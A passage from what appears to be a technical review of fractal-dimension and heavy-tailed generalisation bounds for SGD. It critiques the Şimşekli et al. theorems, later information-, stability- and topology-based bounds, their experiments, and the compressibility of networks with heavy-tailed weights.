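Theorem 2 replaces $d_H$ with the dimension of the path that training actually took, and it drops the countable data space. In exchange it needs H5, which limits how strongly the path may depend on the data. Let $A$ be any event that concerns the training losses and $E$ any event that concerns which small balls the path hits. H5 requires a constant $M\ge1$ such that

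$$\mathbb P(A\cap E)\le M\,\mathbb P(A)\,\mathbb P(E).$$

At $M=1$ the path and the training losses are independent. Şimşekli and colleagues say the condition is hard to verify in practice, and they did not estimate $M$ for any of their networks.

The version of Theorem 2 that appeared at NeurIPS in 2020 gave the bound

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\dim_H\mathcal W_S\,\log(nK^2)}{n}+\frac{\log(4M/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

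In the journal version of December 2021, Şimşekli and colleagues report a mistake in both the statement and the proof. The corrected bound is

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim_H\mathcal W_S+1)\log^2(nK^2)}{n}+\frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

The corrected proof needs the extra logarithm and the added 1 because the ball count can approach its limiting behaviour faster for some datasets than for others. H5 also became stricter. It originally compared the event that the path hits a given ball with the event that the gap at the ball's centre is large. It now covers all events of both kinds, with a single $M$ for every dataset size.

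They also fixed an imprecision that the researcher Vaishnavh Nagarajan had pointed out in the definition of uniform dimension. The original definition covered datasets of only one size $n$, whereas the new one covers all sizes. This seems necessary for Theorem 1, because otherwise the union $\mathcal W$ would change with $n$, and "sufficiently large $n$" would have no fixed meaning.

The table shows the leading terms for $n=50{,}000$, $B=1$ and $K=100$, leaving out the terms with $\gamma$ and $M$.

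| Dimension | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (every parameter counts) | 28 | 179 |
| 2 (Brownian path) | 0.040 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.035 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.22 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from replacing the million parameters with the dimension of the path, which is already only 2 with Brownian noise. Going from Gaussian noise to $\alpha=1$ reduces the first bound by a further factor of 1.4 and the second by 1.2. A reviewer of the paper by Şimşekli and colleagues likewise asked what the heavy tails add beyond a constant factor. On the narrow range of $\alpha$, Şimşekli and colleagues respond that the estimated $\alpha$ falls towards zero as networks get deeper, but the gradient term makes it doubtful that the path's dimension can fall below 1.

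Gradient descent in continuous time, without noise, follows a smooth curve of dimension 1, so its leading term is lower than that of training with stable noise for any $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. By this measure, removing Gaussian noise helps more than making it heavy-tailed, which is an odd result for a theory meant to explain the benefits of noisy training.

Şimşekli and colleagues also proved a variant of Theorem 1 that replaces $\log n$ with any function that grows to infinity, such as $\log\log n$. But the whole bound is then multiplied by the diameter of $\mathcal W$, by $K$ and by an unspecified constant. With the numbers above and dimension 2, the bound is about equal to the diameter times the constant, so it is worse than the original unless that product is small.

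### How much the dependence constant hides

The very small numbers for Brownian noise suggest that the hard part of generalisation is not in the dimension, and in Theorem 2 much of it is in $M$.

Once the algorithm's random choices are fixed, the path is a function of the dataset. Suppose the training losses and the path each determine whether some event of probability $p$ occurred. Using this event as both $A$ and $E$ in H5 gives $p\le Mp^2$, so $M$ is at least $1/p$. If every data point contains one random bit, and the losses and the path each determine all $n$ bits, then each combination of bits has probability $2^{-n}$, so $M\ge2^n$. The corrected bound is then at least $2\sqrt{\log2}\approx1.67$, whatever the dimension of the path. Since H5 now requires the same constant for every $n$, no finite $M$ would satisfy it.

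This example is extreme, but networks that memorise their training data may not be far from it. At dimension 2, with the numbers in the table, the corrected bound stays below 1 only if $\log M$ is less than about 11,300, which is equivalent to a third of a bit per data point.

If $M$ were 1, on the other hand, there would be no need for fractals. The path would be independent of the data, so one could apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to each SGD iterate. For 50,000 iterates and $\gamma=0.05$, the union bound gives

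$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2\cdot50{,}000/0.05)}{2\cdot50{,}000}}\approx0.012.$$

This is lower than every entry in the table and doesn't depend on the tails. Later bounds are meant to remove $M$ or to treat discrete steps directly (see "Later bounds based on the shape of the training path").

### SGD's own path has no such dimension

A finite training run visits finitely many parameter vectors, and even an endless one visits only countably many, so the set of iterates has Hausdorff dimension 0. Setting $d_H=0$ in Theorem 1 would remove the leading term, but the proof does not cover this case because its allowance for constants equals the dimension and would also be 0.

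Şimşekli and colleagues suggest fitting SGD into their framework by joining successive iterates with straight lines. The resulting path consists of line segments, so its dimension is at most 1, regardless of the step size, the batch size or the tails of the noise. Every run would then have the same leading term of 0.028, and the bound could not explain why some runs generalise better than others. Only the Lévy-driven SDE has a dimension that varies with $\alpha$, so the result concerns that proxy.

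The idea may still hold in a weaker form at the scale of real steps. If most steps are tiny and a few are very long, the iterates form tight clusters, and the union bound needs only one ball per cluster. But the bound depends on the number of balls only through its logarithm, so reducing 50,000 iterates to 5,000 clusters would lower the bound above only from 0.012 to 0.011, ignoring the small error from the radius of the balls.

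### Small jumps set the dimension

Even for the proxy, the dimension of the path and the heaviness of the tail are different properties. The Blumenthal–Getoor index is defined using the limit as $\xi$ goes to infinity, which corresponds to short distances. According to *Entropic Compressibility of Lévy Processes* (2020), Blumenthal and Getoor introduced the index in 1961 to describe how Lévy processes behave over small times. The tail index depends instead on the largest jumps.

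In an α-stable process, jumps of length close to $r$ occur at a rate proportional to $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$. This holds for every $r > 0$, so α determines how the rate varies with length for both the smallest and the largest jumps. The table separates the two by changing only the small jumps or only the large ones, for an isotropic process in at least two dimensions.

| Process | Tail index | Dimension of the path |
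|---|---|---|
| Stable, $\alpha=1.5$ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Same, without jumps longer than 1 | none (all moments finite) | 1.5 |
| Same, without jumps shorter than 0.001 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stable, $\alpha=1.5$, plus weak Brownian motion | 1.5 | 2 |
| Jump rate with $\alpha=1.8$ below length 1 and $\alpha=1.2$ above | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In the second row, the stable process has no heavy tail once its jumps longer than 1 are removed, but the dimension in the bound stays the same. The process makes only finitely many such jumps in a finite time, so removing them shifts finitely many pieces of the path, and a shift does not change a piece's dimension.

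Removing the small jumps has the opposite effect. Only finitely many jumps remain, and the process is constant between them, so it visits finitely many points, but its tail is as heavy as before. In the fourth row, the Brownian part adds a term proportional to $\|\xi\|^2$ to the exponent $\psi$, and this term dominates for large $\xi$ however weak the Brownian motion is. The SDE in the 2020 paper allows such a term, and the exit-time proof by Nguyen and colleagues even requires one. With this term, the bound is the same as for purely Gaussian noise.

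The last process has a heavier tail than the first but a path of higher dimension, so its bound is larger. Heavier tails therefore give a smaller bound within the stable family, but not for jump processes in general. Şimşekli and colleagues write that the dimension "solely depends on the tail behavior of the process", which holds only because they chose a noise model in which one $\alpha$ describes both small and large jumps. There is no reason to expect this of SGD, since it has no movements shorter than a single step.

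### The experiments

Şimşekli and colleagues first tried an artificial case in which H5 holds exactly. They simulated a 10-dimensional stable process that did not depend on the data, and used its values as the parameters of a logistic regression. The population had 100,000 points drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clusters. They ran the process for 1,000 steps, drew random training sets from the population and recorded the largest gap along the path. For every training-set size, the average of this gap fell as $\alpha$ fell. This agrees with the theorems, but the simulated path had only 1,000 points, so its dimension was 0 at every $\alpha$. Tighter clustering of the points might explain the smaller gap instead. Because the process did not depend on the data, the experiment also doesn't show how $M$ behaves in training.

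In the main experiment, Şimşekli and colleagues trained VGG networks with 4 to 19 layers and 1.3 million to 20 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They trained each network for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.01 and batch sizes from 32 to 256. They did not use batch normalisation or dropout, which can also affect generalisation.

They inferred the dimension from a model of SGD rather than measuring it on any path. They assumed that near the final minimum SGD behaves like a stable process with a separate $\alpha$ for each layer, so the Blumenthal–Getoor index is the largest of these values. They estimated each layer's $\alpha$ by applying the estimator of Mohammadi and co-authors to the iterates of the last epoch. Whole SGD iterates contain no information about the infinitely small jumps that determine the dimension. The experiment therefore tests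 whether this estimate predicts the gap, which is useful to know, but not whether the path's dimension does.

The estimated index predicted the gap, measured as training accuracy minus test accuracy. Networks with a higher index had larger gaps across a range of depths, step sizes and batch sizes. The 4-layer network had a much higher index and a much larger gap than the others despite having far fewer parameters, so ranking the networks by parameter count would have given the wrong order.

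The 2020 paper compares its index with two other predictors. The ratio $\eta/b$ of step size to batch size tracked the gap in networks with 16 and 19 layers but failed in shallower ones. Martin and Mahoney's measure, which comes from the eigenvalue spectra of the weight matrices, also failed in networks with few layers. The paper reports that its own index correlated best with the gap, but it gives no correlation coefficients.

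The sizes of the gaps are hard to reconcile with Theorem 1. The plot in the NeurIPS version marks gaps from 20 to 35 percentage points and index values from 0.75 to 2.25, though these ranges are only a rough guide because the journal version reports a mistake in that figure. Even a gap of 20 percentage points, or 0.2, is five times the leading term of 0.040 for a Brownian path. The Lipschitz constant $K$ would have to be about $10^{106}$ for the bound to reach 0.2 at dimension 2. This doesn't formally contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a Lipschitz loss, but it does suggest that at least one of the other conditions fails badly for these networks, most likely H4 or the threshold on $n$.

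The correlation may also have other causes. Depth, step size and batch size all affect how far training gets and how much the weights move in the last epoch. A reviewer of the paper by Şimşekli and colleagues noticed that the trend in the plot has a different slope at each depth. The trend therefore holds within each depth, but the same index can correspond to different generalisation gaps at different depths. Successive iterates are also strongly correlated, especially at small step sizes, which pulls the estimated index towards 1. The estimate may therefore partly reflect how slowly the weights were moving. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* found similar confounding for later measures of fractal dimension.

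## Later bounds based on the shape of the training path

The 2020 theorems rely on a continuous-time model of SGD, the regularity assumption H4, a Lipschitz loss, and a constant $M$ that limits how strongly the path depends on the data. Later papers removed the first three assumptions, usually one at a time. The dependence on the data was much harder to remove, and most later bounds restate it as a mutual-information term.

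### How much the path reveals about the data

Let $S$ be the dataset and $\mathcal W$ the set of parameter values on the training path. Leaving out constants and logarithms, most of the later bounds have the form

$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal W}\big(L(w)-\hat L_S(w)\big)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of }\mathcal W+I_\infty(S,\mathcal W)+\log(1/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

The complexity is usually a dimension. The other new term is the total mutual information,

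$$I_\infty(S,\mathcal W)=\log\,\sup_B\frac{\mathbb P\big((S,\mathcal W)\in B\big)}{\mathbb P\big((S',\mathcal W)\in B\big)},$$

where $S'$ is a fresh dataset that has nothing to do with the path, and $B$ ranges over all events about the pair. If the path is independent of the data, the ratio is always 1 and the term is zero. It plays the same role as $\log M$ in the 2020 bound.

Ordinary mutual information averages the logarithm of such a ratio, while total mutual information takes the logarithm's largest value. In the earlier example with one random bit per data point, suppose that training copies the bits into the parameters with probability 0.001 and otherwise ignores the data. The ordinary mutual information is then $0.001\,n\log2$, but the total is $n\log2$, which alone adds about 0.83 to the bound.

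With continuous data the term can be infinite, for example in gradient descent without noise, because the first step is an exact function of the dataset. Dupuis and Viallard (2023), in *From Mutual Information to Expected Dynamics*, describe the term as impossible to compute and potentially infinite. *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed SGD with General Loss Functions* (2023) adds that, in general, it cannot be controlled in an interpretable way.

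Stable noise probably makes this worse. Over a short time, Brownian noise is much larger than the gradient's contribution and obscures it. A pure α-stable process with $\alpha<2$ moves only by jumps, so an observer with the complete path could identify and subtract every jump and recover the training gradient exactly. The bounds use only the set of visited points, without the times, so this doesn't prove that their information term is infinite. But going from Brownian to stable noise lowers the dimension only slightly and could raise the information term by far more.

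### Lower tail exponents

A finite list of iterates has dimension 0, so a theory of discrete steps needs another way to measure how tightly the path clusters. Hodgkinson, Simsekli and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Bounds using Lower Tail Exponents in Stochastic Optimizers*, used the probability of very short steps. If SGD is at a local minimum $w^*$, the lower tail exponent $\kappa$ satisfies

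$$\mathbb P\big(\|w_{k+1}-w^*\|\le r\,\big|\,w_k=w^*\big)\approx c\,r^{\kappa}\quad\text{as } r\to0.$$

(This exponent is $\alpha$ in the paper.) When the radius shrinks tenfold, the probability falls tenfold at $\kappa=1$ and a thousandfold at $\kappa=3$. Tiny steps are therefore comparatively common when $\kappa$ is small.

The tail index describes the longest steps instead. For a single step in $d$ dimensions, the two exponents can be completely different:

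| Distribution of the step | Tail index | Lower tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | none (all moments finite) | $d$ |
| Isotropic stable, $\alpha=1.5$ | 1.5 | $d$ |
| Random direction, length uniform between 0 and 1 | none (all moments finite) | 1 |

Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that the lower and upper tail exponents are equal for a continuous-time stable process. This is true if one averages the probability of a small displacement over all times between 0 and 1, because very short times make small displacements common. But a stable step of fixed duration has a smooth, positive density at zero, so in a network with a million parameters its lower tail exponent is a million, however heavy its upper tail.

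Their bound measures the path with the Fernique–Talagrand functional, which comes from the theory of Gaussian processes:

$$\Phi(\mathcal W)=\inf_\mu\,\sup_{w\in\mathcal W}\,\frac1\rho\int_0^\rho\sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\mu(B_r(w))}}\;dr.$$

Here $\mu$ spreads a total mass of 1 over the path, $B_r(w)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $w$, and $\rho$ is a fixed scale. The functional is small if one can place the mass so that every point has plenty of it nearby. For a loss between 0 and $B$ with Lipschitz constant $K$, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

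$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal W}|L(w)-\hat L_S(w)|\le C\left(\frac{\Phi(\mathcal W)}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\gamma)+I_\infty(S,\mathcal W)}{n}}\right),$$

where $C$ is a universal constant times the larger of $B$ and $K\rho$. This drops both H4 and continuous time, but keeps the Lipschitz loss and the information term.

If the $m$ iterates of a discrete path have equal mass, every ball around an iterate has mass at least $1/m$, so the functional $\Phi$ is at most $\sqrt{\log m}$, or 2.3 for 200 iterates. With $n=50{,}000$, even perfect clustering of those 200 iterates can lower the bound by only about $0.01\,C$.

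To bring in $\kappa$, Hodgkinson and colleagues assume that SGD near a minimum resembles a random walk with independent steps, and that sums of these steps also have lower tail exponent $\kappa$. The expected value of $\Phi$ is then at most a constant times $\sqrt\kappa$, plus an error of

$$\sqrt{\log(m+1)}\,\big(\zeta+m\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big).$$

Here $\zeta$ is the probability of leaving the neighbourhood within $m$ steps, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between SGD's steps and those of the random walk. This distance reaches its maximum of 1 between any distribution with finitely many values and any continuous one. Offline SGD has only finitely many possible next steps, so for a continuous random walk with $m=200$ the error exceeds 460. The corollary suits online SGD with continuous data much better, and in the paper's formal model the optimiser draws fresh data at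 every step.

In the experiments, they trained three networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy, ran 200 more steps and fitted a power law to the inverse step lengths. The fitted exponent rose with the generalisation gap in every setting, with p-values between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-4}$, and changed steadily with $\eta/b$. They left open whether the exponent itself matters or only its correlation with the step size and batch size. The fits used single steps, although the corollary requires the same exponent for sums of steps. For steps in independent random directions in high dimensions, the sum of two steps generally has twice the exponent of a single step.

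### Estimating the dimension from the iterates

In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) kept the path's dimension in the bound but estimated it without a model of the noise. They joined $k$ points from the path into a tree with the smallest possible total length. For a set of dimension $D>1$, this length typically grows like $k^{1-1/D}$. If $m$ is the slope of the logarithm of the length against $\log k$, the estimated dimension is $1/(1-m)$. For example, if four times as many points make the tree twice as long, the slope is 1/2 and the estimated dimension is 2.

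The tree's edges correspond to persistent homology of degree 0, which records how points merge into groups as the linking distance grows. For every bounded set, the persistent-homology dimension equals the upper Minkowski dimension. A union bound over balls of equal radius requires this dimension, so the new bound needs neither H4 nor a Feller process. It is otherwise the same as the corrected Theorem 2 of 2020, including the Lipschitz loss and $M$.

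On simulated stable processes in 128 dimensions, with indices between 1 and 2, the estimate was close to the true dimension but slightly too high. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, Kendall's rank correlation between the estimated dimension and the gap was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at batch sizes of 64, 100 and 128. Birdal and colleagues also added the estimated dimension to the training loss of a LeNet-5. Test accuracy improved, mostly at learning rates at which the network otherwise trained badly.

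For real SGD, the estimate depends on much more than tails. Iterates that drift in a straight line give an estimate of 1. A random walk in many dimensions gives 2 if its steps have finite variance. If SGD bounces around a minimum so fast that its iterates are almost independent, then in high dimensions they are all about equally far apart. The tree length is then proportional to the number of points, and the estimate goes to infinity. The learning rate affects the drift and the correlation between iterates, so it can change the estimate without changing any tail.

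Euclidean distance also ignores what the network computes. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, replaced it with the average change in loss on the training set,

$$\rho_S(w,w')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\ell(w,z_i)-\ell(w',z_i)|.$$

Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden neurons are then at distance 0. Because the distance is defined using the loss, the loss only has to be bounded and continuous, not Lipschitz. The estimation method stays the same, with $\rho_S$ in place of Euclidean distance. The error rate would always give a dimension of 0, because $n$ right-or-wrong answers have finitely many combinations. The experiments therefore use the cross-entropy loss to measure the dimension, even when the gap is in accuracy.

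The drawback is a worse information term. The proof divides the path into about $\sqrt n$ slices by population loss and covers each slice with balls. The information term is the largest total mutual information between the dataset and any of these coverings, which depend on the data through both the path and the distance. It becomes the simpler $I_\infty(S,\mathcal W)$ under an extra assumption, geometric stability, which requires the coverings to change little when one data point is removed from the calculation of the distance. If the change is of order $1/n$, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, and at $n=50{,}000$ the first factor is about six times larger than the second.

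### Expected dynamics and random sets

Dupuis and Viallard removed the information term by comparing two runs. The run $W_t$ follows the gradient of the training loss, and $Y_t$ follows the gradient of the population loss. Both start at the same point and receive the same α-stable noise. Since $Y_t$ does not depend on the dataset, a union bound can be applied to its path without an information term. The bound then includes the term $2K\sup_t\|W_t-Y_t\|$, which is the most that the generalisation gap can differ between the two paths.

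The shared noise cancels in $W_t-Y_t$, so only the gradients can separate the runs. Let $G$ be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference between the training and population gradients along the path of $Y_t$. Then

$$\sup_{t\le T}\|W_t-Y_t\|\le\epsilon\,\frac{e^{GT}-1}{G}.$$

The difference $\epsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{\text{dimension}/n}$, but the other factor is about $10^{43}$ for a thousand steps of size 0.1 ($T=100$) at $G=1$. A second version of the bound averages over the path and adds Gaussian noise to its points, which makes the term with the large constant shrink faster as $n$ grows.

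This approach again assumes a Lipschitz loss, noise that exactly follows a stable distribution, and equal Hausdorff and Minkowski dimensions. Heavy tails affect the bound only through the dimension, which is at most $\alpha$ under these assumptions. The cancellation that removes the information term would work equally well with Gaussian noise.

Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, kept an information term but made it smaller. In a PAC-Bayesian bound, one fixes a distribution $\pi$ before seeing the data and pays for the difference between $\pi$ and the distribution that training produces. Here both are distributions over whole paths. If $\rho_S$ is the distribution of the path after training on $S$, the cost is

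$$\log\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(\mathcal W),$$

which compares how likely the observed path is under the two distributions. The best choice on average is to let $\pi$ be the mixture of $\rho_S$ over all possible datasets. The cost then averages to ordinary mutual information and never exceeds the total version. But nobody can compute that mixture without knowing the data distribution.

For any $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance, their bound on the largest gap is

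$$2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal W)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(\mathcal W)+\log\frac1\gamma\right)+\frac{9\lambda B^2}{8n}.$$

The first term is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses at some point on the path can match random plus and minus signs. One can bound it with either the Euclidean or the loss-based dimension, which gives the better $n^{-1/2}$ rate without geometric stability. Even with the best $\lambda$, the information term $I$ adds about $2.1B\sqrt{I/n}$, so for $B=1$ the bound is vacuous once $I$ reaches about a third of a bit per data point.

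They obtained an explicit bound in only one case, gradient descent with added Brownian noise, which is light-tailed. They bounded the average worst gap by a multiple of the square root of the accumulated squared gradient divided by the product of $n$ and the noise variance. The calculation compares the probability of a path under different gradients. With pure stable noise, full paths with different gradients have distributions that do not overlap, so the same calculation gives an infinite bound.

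### Does the dimension predict the gap?

The main independent test is *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, by Charlie Tan, Inés García-Redondo and three co-authors. They repeated the 2023 experiments by Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli with six learning rates and six batch sizes. They trained fully connected networks with five or seven layers on California house prices or MNIST, and an AlexNet on CIFAR-10. After each network converged, they ran 5,000 more steps of SGD and estimated both dimensions from those iterates.

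The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the generalisation gap. The fourth column gives the value that Dupuis and colleagues reported in 2023 for the loss-based dimension.

| Task | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Loss-based, 2023 | Norm of the parameters | $\eta/b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 5 layers | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| House prices, 7 layers | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
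| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.73 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.85 | −0.31 | 0.93 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

Most of the original correlations held up. The exception is AlexNet, where a few runs with high learning rates had very high loss-based dimensions but small gaps. Tan's group could not find out why the earlier experiments had no such runs. Fast movement around the minimum could explain the high dimensions by making the iterates nearly independent, which would produce very high estimates.

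The length of the parameter vector, a far simpler quantity, had the strongest or nearly the strongest correlation in every row, although the sign of the correlation differs between regression and classification. For the classifiers, the ratio $\eta/b$ almost determines the ranking of the gaps, so any quantity that varies smoothly with $\eta/b$ would look like a good predictor.

To separate the two effects, the group fixed the batch size and corrected for the learning rate. For the five-layer MNIST network, the Euclidean dimension then correlated significantly with the gap only at the smallest of six batch sizes. For house prices, several correlations became strongly negative, down to −0.82. The loss-based dimension did better on the seven-layer MNIST network, where its correlations were all significant and ranged from 0.30 to 0.82.

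A further test checked whether the dimension and the gap are independent at a given learning rate. On MNIST, it did not reject independence in 20 of 24 combinations of network, dimension and batch size. With only ten runs per setting, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. On house prices, the test rejected independence in 20 of 24 cases, but the correlation was often negative, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

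Tan's group also deliberately made networks generalise badly by training them to memorise random labels before training them on the correct ones. AlexNets trained this way had higher dimensions, as the theory suggests. But a five-layer network on MNIST and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, trained the same way, had larger gaps and lower dimensions. In another experiment, the group varied the width of a network trained on CIFAR-100, and neither dimension tracked the gap. The gap changed steadily over the critical range of widths, while the Euclidean dimension rose and fell with test accuracy.

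These results are consistent with the theorems. The random labels were assigned to the training images, so the starting point already contained information about the dataset, and the information term could have grown while the dimension fell. Tan's group likewise conjectured that this term may dominate the bounds, though violations of the technical assumptions could also explain the results.

Dupuis and Şimşekli, who helped develop the theory, wrote in their March 2024 slides *Generalization bounds for heavy-tailed SDEs* that fractal approaches work well in some settings but do not predict how the generalisation gap varies with the tail index.

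### Stability in place of information

*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest way so far to avoid the information term. It assumes random set stability, which limits how much replacing one training point can change the losses along the path when the algorithm's random choices stay the same. For any rule that picks a point on the old path, the new path must contain a point whose loss on any example differs from that of the picked point by at most $\beta_n$ on average.

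Now replace $J$ of the $n$ training points with fresh ones. By stability, the losses along the path change by at most $J\beta_n$. The new path is independent of the $J$ points that dropped out, so a standard uniform bound applies to them. If $J$ divides $n$, this gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{w\in\mathcal W}\big(L(w)-\hat L_S(w)\big)\Big]\le2\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Rad}_J(\mathcal W)\big]+2J\beta_n,$$

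where $\mathrm{Rad}_J$ is the Rademacher complexity on $J$ independent points. A larger $J$ reduces the first term and increases the second. The best compromise is of order $\beta_n^{1/3}$, or $n^{-1/3}$ if $\beta_n$ is of order $1/n$. So the bound has no information term, but it shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$ and controls only the average gap.

The complexity term can still use a dimension, but Tuci and colleagues mostly prefer two measures that Rayna Andreeva and co-authors proposed in 2024, after arguing that dimensions suit discrete optimisers badly. One is essentially the length of the tree that Birdal and colleagues used, without fitting a growth rate. The other, positive magnitude, behaves like an effective number of distinct points at a chosen scale.

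They fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a graph network on images from MNIST, using the Adam optimiser. The largest gaps along the path were between 4.6 and 12.8 percentage points, and the bounds were between 48 and 105. The bounds were 8 to 15 times as large as the gaps, but six of the eight were below 100 and so not vacuous. These bounds are somewhat optimistic, because $\beta_n$ should cover every possible example but was estimated from 500.

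These numbers provide little information about topology, because Tuci and colleagues computed them with a standard bound on the Rademacher complexity that uses only the number of iterates. They tested the tree length separately and found that its relationship with the gap became steeper as $n$ grew, as the theory predicts, but the correlation became weaker.

The guarantees for $\beta_n$ are also much weaker than the measurements. For convex, smooth and Lipschitz losses, the guarantee is of order $T^2/n$ after $T$ steps, which is 5 for 500 steps and 50,000 points, ignoring constants. For non-convex losses, the SGD result requires step sizes that shrink like $1/k$ and a projection that keeps the parameters inside a ball, so the parameters cannot have a power-law tail.

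These theorems do not involve heavy tails. Their assumptions do not include a tail index or stable noise, and the exponent $\alpha$ in the tree-length bound is just a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, published in April 2026, names random-set PAC-Bayesian theory and the stability framework of Tuci and colleagues as the two foundations of recent topological bounds. The PAC-Bayesian bounds still have an information term, as in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025).

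Researchers also continue to propose fractal predictors, even without tighter bounds. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) describes recent measures based on local perturbations of the parameters, which do not need the whole training path. These measures require much less computation, but they no longer measure the path, whose jumps originally connected fractal dimension to heavy tails.

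## Heavy-tailed weights and compressible networks

Barsbey and colleagues linked heavy tails to generalisation through a network's final weights, whereas the bounds in the last two sections concern the path that SGD takes. If the weights behave like independent draws from a distribution with a tail index below 2, a few very large weights account for nearly all of the squared norm (the sum of the squared weights). Pruning the network by setting the other weights to zero then changes the weight vector by only a small fraction of its length. There are far fewer networks with few non-zero weights than full-size networks, so a union bound over the pruned networks gives a tighter generalisation bound.

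### What the largest weights hold

If the weights follow a pure power law, with $\mathbb P(|X|>t)=t^{-\alpha}$ for $t\ge1$, the $i$-th largest of $d$ independent weights is roughly $(d/i)^{1/\alpha}$ in absolute value, and its square is proportional to $i^{-2/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1.5$ the squares have relative sizes 1, 0.40, 0.23 and so on. The sum of this series converges, so the first few terms dominate however many weights follow. The table gives the typical share of the squared norm that comes from the largest 1% of the weights.

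| Distribution of the weights | 100,000 weights | 10 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Gaussian, with standard deviations that vary (their logarithms are normal with standard deviation 1) | about 50% | about 50% |
| Power law, $\alpha=1.9$ | about 73% | about 82% |
| Power law, $\alpha=1.5$ | about 95% | about 99% |

The power-law shares vary between samples. At $\alpha=1.5$ with 100,000 weights, about four samples in five give a share between 90% and 99%.

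The pruning error vanishes as width grows because of a limit theorem from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals from few measurements. Rémi Gribonval, Volkan Cevher and Mike Davies proved it, as did Arash Amini, Michael Unser and Farokh Marvasti at about the same time. Let $w^{(\kappa d)}$ be the weight vector after keeping only the largest fraction $\kappa$ of its $d$ entries. If the entries are independent draws from one distribution with infinite variance, then for every $\kappa>0$, with probability 1,

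$$\frac{\|w-w^{(\kappa d)}\|}{\|w\|}\to0\quad\text{as } d\to\infty.$$

This follows from the law of large numbers. The pruned weights all lie below a roughly fixed threshold, so the sum of their squares divided by $d$ converges to a finite value. When the variance is infinite, the same average over all the weights grows without limit, so the ratio of the two tends to zero. When the variance is finite, both averages converge and the ratio stays above zero, as in the first two rows of the table.

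Convergence is very slow when $\alpha$ is close to 2. For the largest 1% of the weights to hold 99% of the squared norm, a network with power-law weights needs about ten million of them if $\alpha=1.5$, but about $10^{27}$ if $\alpha=1.9$. Most of the network averages of $\alpha$ that Barsbey and colleagues estimated were between 1.8 and 2.

### From the limit theorem to trained networks

To apply the theorem, Barsbey and colleagues assume that the weights in a very wide layer end up as independent draws from one heavy-tailed distribution. They acknowledge that this may not always hold. The assumption combines two results from different settings. The first is that weights in a very wide network can stay independent during training if they start independent. In the version proved for SGD, which covers networks with one hidden layer, the limiting distribution has finite variance. The second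 is that SGD can have a heavy-tailed stationary distribution. The proofs of this result assume online SGD, which requires an infinite supply of data.

The proofs work for weakly dependent weights as well as independent ones, provided that averages over a long sequence of the weights still converge to the averages of their common distribution.

Under these assumptions, the relative error goes to zero for three kinds of pruning. The first removes the smallest weights, either within each layer or across the whole network, though pruning across the network requires all layers to have the same limiting distribution. The second removes the smallest singular values of a weight matrix. Barsbey and colleagues assume symmetric stable weights here only to simplify the notation, and their proof also covers many other symmetric heavy-tailed distributions. With stable weights, the eigenvalues of the suitably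 scaled matrix $W^\top W$ behave like independent draws from a distribution with tail index $\alpha/2$. The third removes whole columns of a weight matrix, which removes whole neurons.

Strong dependence between weights removes the benefit entirely, as Barsbey and colleagues showed with artificial 500 × 500 matrices whose tail indices lay between 1.75 and 2. Heavier tails allowed more pruning when the entries were independent, but not when they all came from one jointly stable, rotationally symmetric distribution. Such a jointly distributed matrix is a Gaussian matrix multiplied by a single heavy-tailed random number, so its entries have exactly the same relative sizes as those of the Gaussian matrix. Each weight can therefore be heavy-tailed across training runs while every individual network is as hard to prune as a Gaussian one.

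### The bound for the pruned network

The generalisation bound uses a stricter training error, which counts an example as wrong unless the score of the correct class beats every other score by more than a margin $\gamma$. Let $L_0$ be the ordinary error rate on the data distribution, $\hat L_\gamma$ the training error with margin $\gamma$, and $\hat w$ the pruned network. With high probability,

$$L_0(\hat w)\le\hat L_\gamma(w)+\big(A+\sqrt d\big)\sqrt{\frac{(\kappa+\epsilon_\kappa)\log n}{n}}.$$

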